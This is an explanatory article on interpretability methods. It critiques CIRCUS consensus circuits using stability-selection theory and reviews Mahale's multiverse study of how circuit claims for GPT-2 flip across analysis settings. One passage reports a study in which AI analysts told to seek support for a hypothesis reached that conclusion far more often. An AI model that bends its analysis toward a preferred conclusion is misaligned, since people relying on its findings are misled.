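Counting how often an edge survives resembles stability selection, an established statistical method with a proven limit on false selections. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed it in *Stability Selection* (2008) for problems with many more variables than cases. It starts with an existing method for selecting variables, which has a tuning value that controls how many it selects. Stability selection runs that method on many random halves of the data, usually about 100, and records how often it selects each variable at each tuning value. It keeps a variable if its highest frequency across the tuning values reaches a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

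In one test, the researchers used data on 4,088 genes from 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes had no real connection with vitamin production. With the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, only three of the six genes stood out. When they chose its tuning value by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data, the Lasso also selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six stood out clearly. When the researchers also varied the Lasso's penalties at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

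The theorem limits V, the number of irrelevant variables that stability selection keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

Here p is the number of variables, and q is the average number that the original method selects from half the data at any of the tuning values. With p = 1,000, q = 28 and π = 0.9, the limit on the expected number of false selections is 784 / (0.8 × 1,000), or about one. This does not limit the share of selections that are false.

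The proof depends on splitting the data into two halves with no cases in common. On average, an irrelevant variable has at most a q/p = 0.028 chance of being selected in one half. Because the halves are independent, its chance of being selected in both is at most 0.028², or about 0.0008. A variable selected in 90 per cent of half-samples must be selected in both halves of at least 80 per cent of the splits. The chance that an irrelevant variable meets that 80 per cent threshold is at most 0.0008 / 0.8, or about 0.001, so the expected number of irrelevant variables selected from 1,000 is at most about one.

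This argument does not work for CIRCUS, because every setting prunes the same graph with the same weights and so supplies no independent evidence. If the second network, which stands in for the model's MLP layers, represents them badly and so gives an irrelevant edge a high weight, that edge has a high weight under every setting. Its chance of surviving all the thresholds may then equal its chance of surviving the strictest one, which is 0.028 rather than 0.0008. Such errors are a real possibility, since in the largest version that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The graphs' error nodes correct for this mismatch, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the mechanisms may still differ.

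The theorem also assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which in practice means that each has the same chance of selection (*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, 2014). Edges in an attribution graph are unlikely to meet this condition, since an edge into an influential node gets a higher score than an equally strong edge into a minor one. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, use pairs of non-overlapping half-samples to prove limits that do not need this assumption. But their probabilities still come from random subsamples of the data, and an attribution graph for a single prompt has no sample to split. To get such a guarantee for a circuit, an analyst would have to resample prompts, as the bootstrap studies do.

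### When the settings are nested

The consensus may be the same as an ordinary circuit. Suppose the three settings in the earlier example had kept {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. The consensus is again {a, b}, but this time it is identical to the circuit from the first setting, and the other two settings contributed nothing to it.

This happens whenever the circuits are nested. Let the settings produce the edge sets

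E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ … ⊆ E_B

from tightest to loosest. Any edge in E₁ is also in all the other sets, so it belongs to the consensus. Any edge in the consensus is in every set, including E₁. The consensus is therefore E₁, the circuit from the tightest setting. By the same reasoning, the union is E_B, the circuit from the loosest setting.

The inclusion frequencies also become much less informative. If an edge first appears in the k-th of the B nested sets, its frequency is (B − k + 1) / B, which depends only on how far the analyst had to loosen the threshold to include it. When the threshold works by ranking edges, the frequency is a coarse version of that ranking. With five nested settings, it divides the edges into six groups.

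Ameisen and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues, for example, both use a node threshold of 80 per cent, so the same nodes survive and the edges have the same ranking. An edge threshold of 95 per cent keeps fewer edges from the top of that ranking than one of 98 per cent, so the consensus of the two settings is the 95 per cent circuit.

Nesting does less harm in stability selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that when a method only adds variables as its tuning value loosens, each variable's selection frequency is highest at the loosest value, so using the whole range of values is equivalent to using only the loosest. That frequency still differs between variables because it is calculated from random halves of the data. CIRCUS has no other source of variation once its settings are nested.

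### A grid of 25 settings

If tightening either threshold can only remove edges, varying both the node and edge thresholds still produces a consensus that is a single ordinary circuit. Five values for each threshold give 25 settings, and many pairs of the resulting circuits need not be nested, such as those from a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and the reverse. But all 25 circuits contain the one pruned with both thresholds at their tightest, so the consensus is that circuit.

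Whether this happens depends on the pruning algorithm. The code that Ameisen and colleagues published divides each edge's absolute weight by the total entering the same target node, which gives the edge's share of its target's input. A node's influence on the output is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the shares along each path. The code removes the nodes with the least influence, recalculates the shares and influences for the remaining nodes, and scores each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence.

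For a fixed node threshold, changing the edge threshold does not change these scores, so the five circuits at each node threshold are nested and their intersection is the one with the tightest edge threshold. The consensus across all 25 settings therefore depends only on five circuits, one for each node threshold.

The remaining five circuits need not be nested, because removing nodes changes the scores. Suppose an output gets 60 per cent of its input from node t and 40 per cent from node w. Node t gets 20 per cent of its input from node u and 10 per cent from each of eight minor nodes, and no other node has inputs. With all the nodes present, the edge from t to the output scores 0.6, the edge from w to the output scores 0.4, the edge from u to t scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and each minor edge scores 0.06. The top two edges, from t and w to the output, make up 1.0 / 1.6 = 62.5 per cent of the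 total score, so an edge threshold of 60 per cent keeps those two.

A node threshold of 70 per cent removes the eight minor nodes. Node u then supplies all the remaining input to t, so the score of the edge from u to t rises from 0.12 to 0.6. The same edge threshold now keeps that edge and the edge from t to the output, but drops the edge from w. The tighter setting therefore keeps an edge that the looser one drops. Each setting keeps two edges, but their consensus contains only the edge from t to the output.

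A grid can therefore produce a consensus that no single setting produces, but only through this recalculation. To measure how much the grid contributed, the analyst can count the edges in the corner circuit that are missing from the consensus. If there are none, the 25 settings have produced the same result as one. The analyst can also compare only circuits with the same number of edges. Two different circuits of equal size can't be nested, so any difference between them is about which edges matter, not how many to keep.

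### Results on Gemma and Llama

Parekh tested CIRCUS on two small language models, using 50 prompts with Google's Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits retained 80.8 per cent of the influence on Gemma and 89.2 per cent on Llama, and did better than baselines made of the highest-influence edges or random edges. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the settings' circuits. The abstract for the machine learning conference ICML puts the reduction at 28 times and the influence retained at 86 per cent. According to the abstract, the advantage held on 94 per cent of the Gemma prompts and 95 per cent of the Llama prompts, and also appeared on 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science.

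When a run's settings are nested, the influence retained and the wins over the baselines are results for the tightest setting. The analyst also largely chooses the influence retained, because a pruning threshold sets the share of influence to keep. The size ratio compares the tightest setting with the loosest, so the analyst could raise it by adding an even looser setting, without changing the consensus. For a grid, these points hold to the extent that the consensus matches the corner circuit.

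The win over the influence-ranked baseline suggests that the consensus is more than a list of the strongest edges, but the two-step pruning alone could explain it, even if agreement between settings contributed nothing. Removing weak nodes first keeps the circuit from using edges on inputs that barely affect the output. Recalculating the scores then gives more weight to the main route through each remaining node. The baseline has neither advantage because its ranking is made once, on the full graph.

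*Circuit Condensation* removes edges gradually and retrains the model between cuts. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, this kept an accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.450 for pruning to the same size in five stages and 0.026 for a single cut. Above 200 edges, five stages did about as well as gradual pruning. Pruning a fixed graph is a different problem because it involves no retraining, but these results are still a reason to compare the consensus with the tightest single setting, which uses the same two-step procedure, as well as with a one-step ranking.

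On 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the best single setting scored higher than the consensus. Part of this result is built into the comparison, because the best setting was chosen for each prompt after scoring, and an analyst would not know in advance which one to use. A looser setting also tends to retain more influence because it keeps more edges. Even so, this is the result expected from nesting, with the consensus at the strict end of the range and a looser circuit scoring higher on most prompts. A fairer test would fix the number of edges and choose the single setting on separate prompts.

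### Patching and ablation

Activation patching gives more direct evidence because it intervenes on the model and does not rely on the graph's own estimates. The consensus circuits had a patching recovery of 19.4, nearly three times the 6.8 for random controls and about twelve times the 1.6 for matched controls. A matched control is normally harder to beat than a random one because it resembles the circuit under test in some respect that might explain the result. Here the matched controls did worse than the random ones, so the twelvefold gap is not stronger evidence than the threefold gap.

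These results support the claim that the consensus contains parts that affect the model's output. They do not show that agreement between settings is what identified those parts, because strict pruning under one setting would also select strong edges. In a nested family, it would select exactly the same edges as the consensus.

The correlation between inclusion frequency and the effect of ablation (disabling part of the model) was 0.29. If the relationship is linear, inclusion frequency accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the effects. An edge that survives more settings therefore tends to matter more, but its frequency is a poor guide to how much it matters.

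Even this weak correlation may come from influence alone, because inclusion frequency in a nested family is a coarse ranking by influence. Ameisen and colleagues had already found that influence predicts ablation effects. On 20 prompts, they disabled each feature in the graph and measured the change in the features it feeds. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's estimates of influence was 0.72. This is not directly comparable with 0.29, because the models and the measured effects differ. Calculating both correlations on the same edges would show whether inclusion frequency adds anything to the raw influence score.

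### Influence is not output

Parekh also reports a divergence between the consensus circuit and the full graph. It compares two distributions of influence rather than the outputs of two models, so a low value does not mean that the circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour.

Such a divergence can also duplicate the information in the share of influence retained. Suppose the circuit keeps a share R of the influence, and the analyst rescales the kept shares to add up to 1. Each is then 1/R times its original value, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the circuit's distribution from the full one, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is exactly −ln R. For the consensus {a, b} in the five-edge example, R is 0.65 and the divergence is 0.43, and any other set of edges with the same R would have the same divergence.

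Influence can also differ from output because the pruning code uses absolute weights. If one edge raises the score of an answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5, each counts as half of the influence on that answer. A circuit that keeps only the first edge retains 0.5 of the influence but gives a score of 5, while the full graph gives 0. A circuit that drops both edges retains none of the influence but also gives 0. To find out whether a consensus circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the analyst has to measure its circuit error, as Méloux and colleagues do.

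## Circuits found under thousands of combinations of settings

CIRCUS varies only the two thresholds that prune a finished graph. An analyst who searches for a circuit from scratch must also choose how to disable an edge, how to corrupt the prompts and how to measure the effect. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of such settings on one model and one task. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short claim about how the model works. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a claim, 73.2 per cent of pairs gave different claims.

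Psychologists developed this method, called multiverse analysis, to find out how far a result depends on the researchers' choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes its original form as a grid of every combination of options that the researcher lists in advance. The researcher runs them all and reports the whole spread of results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gives an example of how results can depend on analysts' choices. When 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

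Bertran and colleagues also gave such tasks to AI analysts. They told some that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look for support for it. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often. The instructions still shifted the results among runs that passed an automated check of their methods. A wide range of acceptable choices therefore makes it easier for an analyst to reach a preferred conclusion.

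### The documentation duty in the EU AI Act

Mahale asks whether a company could use a circuit as evidence in a regulatory filing. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and includes an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the system's outputs. A separate article gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role.

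The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The Act does not require a circuit, and a provider could describe a system's general logic in other ways. Mahale argues that if a provider does file a circuit, a second competent analyst with the same system and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

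### Seven settings

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), using edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version. The grid had seven settings, and every option came from a published implementation:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective (the quantity the search uses to score edges) | 7 |
| Ablation operator (what replaces the activity of a disabled edge) | 7 |
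| Corruption (how the analyst alters the prompts) | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed (which prompts the analyst samples) | 5 |

Five of the seven ablation operators use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. With seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, that makes 1,540 searches. Four metrics and three thresholds then give 18,480 specifications, each a complete combination of settings. One objective failed with a software error in every search, leaving 15,840 specifications. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

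The main version of the claim covers which group of layers dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) and whether its components are sparse, moderate in number or distributed. A coarser version covers only the layers, and a finer one adds the part of the prompt that mattered. Mahale used fixed code to write the claims because a language model could have described the same circuit in different words each time.

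### The flip rate and the filing criterion

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose that five of ten specifications lead to the claim "early layers", three to "late layers" and two to "middle layers". Then F is 1 − (5·4 + 3·2 + 2·1) / (10·9) = 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. With nine equally common claims and a large grid, F would be about 0.89.

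Mahale bases the filing criterion on the modal share, the fraction of specifications that give the most common claim, which is 0.5 in the example. A claim passes at tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α. Mahale set tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent in advance, so the most common claim needs a share of at least 80 per cent to pass at any of them.

Mahale also set a 20 per cent limit on the flip rate of a stable claim, which is stricter than the loosest filing tolerance. If the most common claim has an 80 per cent share, the flip rate is between 32 and 36 per cent, depending on how the other claims split the rest.

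### Early layers or late layers

The 7,561 specifications produced nine different claims. The most common was "early layers, distributed" (41.1 per cent), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5 per cent). Two analysts could therefore use the same model, task and software and locate the behaviour at opposite ends of the network.

The modal share of 41.1 per cent is about half of what the loosest tolerance requires. Mahale tested six versions of the claim, and none passed. The most stable version, intended for people affected by a decision, allowed only two possible statements. Its flip rate was 39.5 per cent and its modal share was 72.9 per cent.

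The flip rate remained high when Mahale standardised only one setting. Comparing only specifications with the same evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4 per cent. Fixing any other setting lowered it by about three percentage points at most, and fixing the seed lowered it by only 0.09 points.

Different samples of prompts could still lead to different claims, even though the figure for the seed is tiny. The other six settings also vary, and they can cause most of the flips whichever seed the analyst uses. To measure the seed's own effect, the analyst would have to change the sample while holding the other six settings fixed, as the bootstrap studies do.

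In the strictest comparison, Mahale limited the claim to layers, leaving out size, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate was 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent limit.

### Ten edges or ten thousand

The threshold rule determines the size of each circuit, which ranges from 10 edges to 10,000, nearly a third of the model's 32,491. Most circuits are at one of these extremes, with 2,492 specifications producing circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 producing circuits of 10,000.

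Mahale warns that this mixture distorts the pooled results. Based on the counts for each size, two circuits give different versions of the main claim 27.5 per cent of the time if they are the same size and about 85 per cent of the time if they are not.

Some of those flips may not be real disagreements. If a search ranks the edges and keeps the top ones, its 10-edge circuit is part of its 10,000-edge circuit. The small circuit might contain only the last few edges before the output and be described as "late layers, sparse", while the large one is described as "early layers, distributed". Mahale's formula still counts this as a flip.

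The very large circuits also make up two thirds of the 3,107 specifications that gave the most common claim, "early layers, distributed". All 2,067 circuits of 10,000 edges gave the same claim, and no other claim about large circuits was common enough to be the one they gave. A circuit of that size may include all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP layers. If the code counts components in three groups of four layers, each group would then have 52, and the circuit would be labeled "early" only because of how the code breaks ties.

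Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between circuits. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge one has a Jaccard index of only 0.001. The median pair scored 0.04, but with Mahale's mixture of sizes, the median would be only 0.05 even if all circuits of equal size were identical and every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one. The mean, which is more informative, was 0.14, about half the 0.29 that this nesting would give, so the circuits do differ in more than size.

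The figure of 27.1 per cent, by contrast, is too low for small circuits. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges supply about 40 per cent of the equal-size pairs, and they never disagreed with others of their own size. Without them, the flip rate for the layers alone rises to about 45 per cent, which is a better estimate for circuits small enough to show where in the model a behaviour occurs.

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent against 42.3 per cent for the random ones. Pooling circuits of all sizes reversed the order, with 73.2 per cent for the discovered circuits and 67.7 per cent for the random ones, because random circuits with 1,000 edges or more touch every component and so can yield only one claim.

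The average at equal sizes still combines opposite results for small and large circuits. At 10 edges, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 45 per cent and random ones 73 per cent. At 1,000 edges, the rates were 51 per cent and zero. The search therefore finds some consistent structure in small circuits, while the perfect agreement of large random circuits comes from how the claim is defined.

### The discarded specifications

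No circuit met the threshold for 8,279 of the 15,840 specifications (52.3 per cent), so they produced no claim to compare and were discarded. The discard rate depended heavily on the metric. It was 0.3 per cent for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the analyst removes the circuit, and 77.9 per cent for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. It was 63.0 per cent for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 67.9 per cent for the logit difference.

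Even if every discarded specification had given the most common claim, that claim's share would have been 71.9 per cent, still below the 80 per cent needed to meet the filing criterion. If "no circuit" counts as a tenth result, the flip rate is 67 per cent and the most common claim's share falls to 20 per cent.

The discards skew the other figures towards comprehensiveness, which was a quarter of the planned grid but accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving specifications and 77 per cent of the pairs that share a metric. The flip rate of 59.4 per cent after fixing the metric therefore mainly reflects comprehensiveness. If a regulator required sufficiency instead, the rate could be different, and analysts would often have no circuit to file.

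Selecting circuits by comprehensiveness may also have let in some that cannot perform the task. Removing ten important edges can break a behaviour even if those ten edges cannot produce it by themselves. The smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts, the accuracy expected from guessing between the two names in an IOI prompt.

### Two correct circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits can also be equally correct. Suppose a small network must output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden units. Unit 1 is active when A or B is 1, unit 2 when both are 1, unit 3 when only A is, and unit 4 when only B is. The network adds units 1, 3 and 4, subtracts unit 2, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

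| A, B | Units 1 and 2 alone | Units 3 and 4 alone | Whole network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 give the right answer in all four cases, and so do units 3 and 4. The two circuits share no hidden units and follow different rules. Both reproduce the network's output without error, so testing for this cannot determine which is "the" explanation, a problem called non-identifiability.

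Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study led by Méloux that listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions of this kind. A network often had several circuits with zero error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

A flip in Mahale's grid might therefore mean only that two searches returned different circuits from a set of equally good ones. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found with common and rare words are evidence that such sets exist. They took the core edges, which the search selected for every group of words, and added the edges it selected for only one group. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that group and by 0.73 on the others. Circuits made of the added edges alone had zero accuracy, and only 1 to 2 per cent of these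 edges appeared in all three repeats of the search.

They also replaced the model's internal activity on a prompt from one group with its activity on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement activity at least 94 per cent of the time, so activity from common and rare words was largely interchangeable.

The results were different in the small models trained to use two rules, which direct ablation had confirmed used different components for each rule. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for pairs for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

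This evidence does not necessarily apply to Mahale's grid, because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search settings fixed. Their circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. When they switched the search method to EAP-IG, circuits of the same size in models above 160 million weights recovered only 2 to 15 per cent, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for their usual method. Many of Mahale's small circuits also performed poorly, so they may not be equally good versions of one mechanism.

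### Cohen's kappa and near-chance circuits

Mahale's reply to the objection is that the circuits succeed and fail on different prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of prompts. Cohen's kappa adjusts such agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would have. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale obtained a kappa of 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of 59.7 per cent, and concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

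Circuits with near-chance accuracy would produce this low kappa anyway. If two circuits each guess between two names, they agree on about half of the prompts. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is about 0. In about a third of the specifications, the 10-edge circuits have accuracy near one half. Their low kappa reflects poor performance and is little evidence about the mechanism.

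Larger circuits reached an accuracy of 0.95, yet kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. Independent errors can explain the low kappa, but poor performance cannot. Suppose two circuits use the same mechanism, but noise makes each one wrong on an independent random 5 per cent of prompts. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of prompts, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Kappa measures whether the circuits make the same errors, which they need not do even if they use the same mechanism.

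Makou and colleagues obtained similar values for circuits that they consider equivalent. Pairs of circuits for the same group of words had a kappa near 0, while pairs for different groups had 0.15 to 0.27. If the circuits were specialised, pairs for the same group would have the higher kappa. One possible reason for the reversal is that each repeat for a group used newly generated prompts. If the calculation matched answers by their position in the test set, it compared answers to different prompts, and kappa would be near 0 whatever the circuits did.

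The same problem could affect Mahale's result, because Mahale reused this measure unchanged and does not state whether the circuits in each pair answered the same prompts. With five seeds and two prompt variants, only about a tenth of pairs share both the seed and the variant. If those pairs had a kappa of 0.15 and the rest had 0, the average would be 0.015.

A low kappa therefore does not resolve the objection. A more direct test would be to swap the edges that differ between circuits that perform the task well and measure whether accuracy changes, as Makou and colleagues did.

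### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

Faithfulness scores also depend on the analyst's settings, so keeping only the most faithful circuits may not reduce the flips. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), in which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that small changes to the ablation procedure could strongly affect the score. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

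Makou and colleagues compare two such choices. An analyst can keep only the edges in the circuit, or every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in it. In their largest model, the second choice raised the accuracy of the shared core by 0.85, from about 0.12 to about 0.97. The same circuit would therefore be judged a failure under the first choice and almost complete under the second.

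The replacement activity matters as much. In that model, adding the same edges raised accuracy by 0.76 when the disabled edges carried activity from corrupted prompts, but by only 0.004 when the disabled edges carried zeros. Zeros can take a network far from its normal activity, so the small gain may reflect damage to the whole network more than the value of the added edges.

In Mahale's grid, the interaction between ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for only 0.7 per cent. But fixing the metric lowered the flip rate by 14 percentage points, and fixing the ablation operator lowered it by only three. A regulator that standardised the setting with the largest effect on circuit size would therefore leave most of the disagreement between claims unresolved.

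### Passing the filing test

Mahale proposes that anyone who files a circuit with a regulator should list the defensible settings with citations, publish the code that turns circuits into claims, and report the modal share, the flip rate and the discards. The regulator would then not have to decide which setting is correct.

The filer would still decide which settings count. Every circuit of 10,000 edges in Mahale's study led to the same claim, so a filer who listed only settings that produce such circuits would have a modal share of 100 per cent. The claim would be perfectly stable, like a constant attribution, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

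Adding settings can lower the flip rate as well as raise it, because the rate is an average over pairs of specifications. If ten more specifications in the earlier example all gave "early layers", F would fall from 0.69 to 0.43. The measured rate may therefore not be a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the software lacks some defensible options. Balaji and colleagues report a related criticism from Del Giudice and Gangestad, who argue that most multiverse analyses do not justify the options they include. Every option in Mahale's grid has a published source, but this does not show that every combination is sensible or that analysts would choose each combination equally often.

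In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a broader kind of audit. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to published work at any time. The field would develop guidelines from practices that prove useful there, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

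Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and the same caution applies to a modal share. Their proposal would help with the choice of settings, because other researchers could challenge a filer's list of settings. They acknowledge that it would depend on people taking part.

Mahale's results cover one model and one task. When the paper appeared on 12 August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture, but had not run it. The plan uses 924 searches and three seeds instead of five. It keeps the same metrics and thresholds, so circuit sizes could again vary widely, and the flip rates at equal sizes will be the most useful figures to compare.
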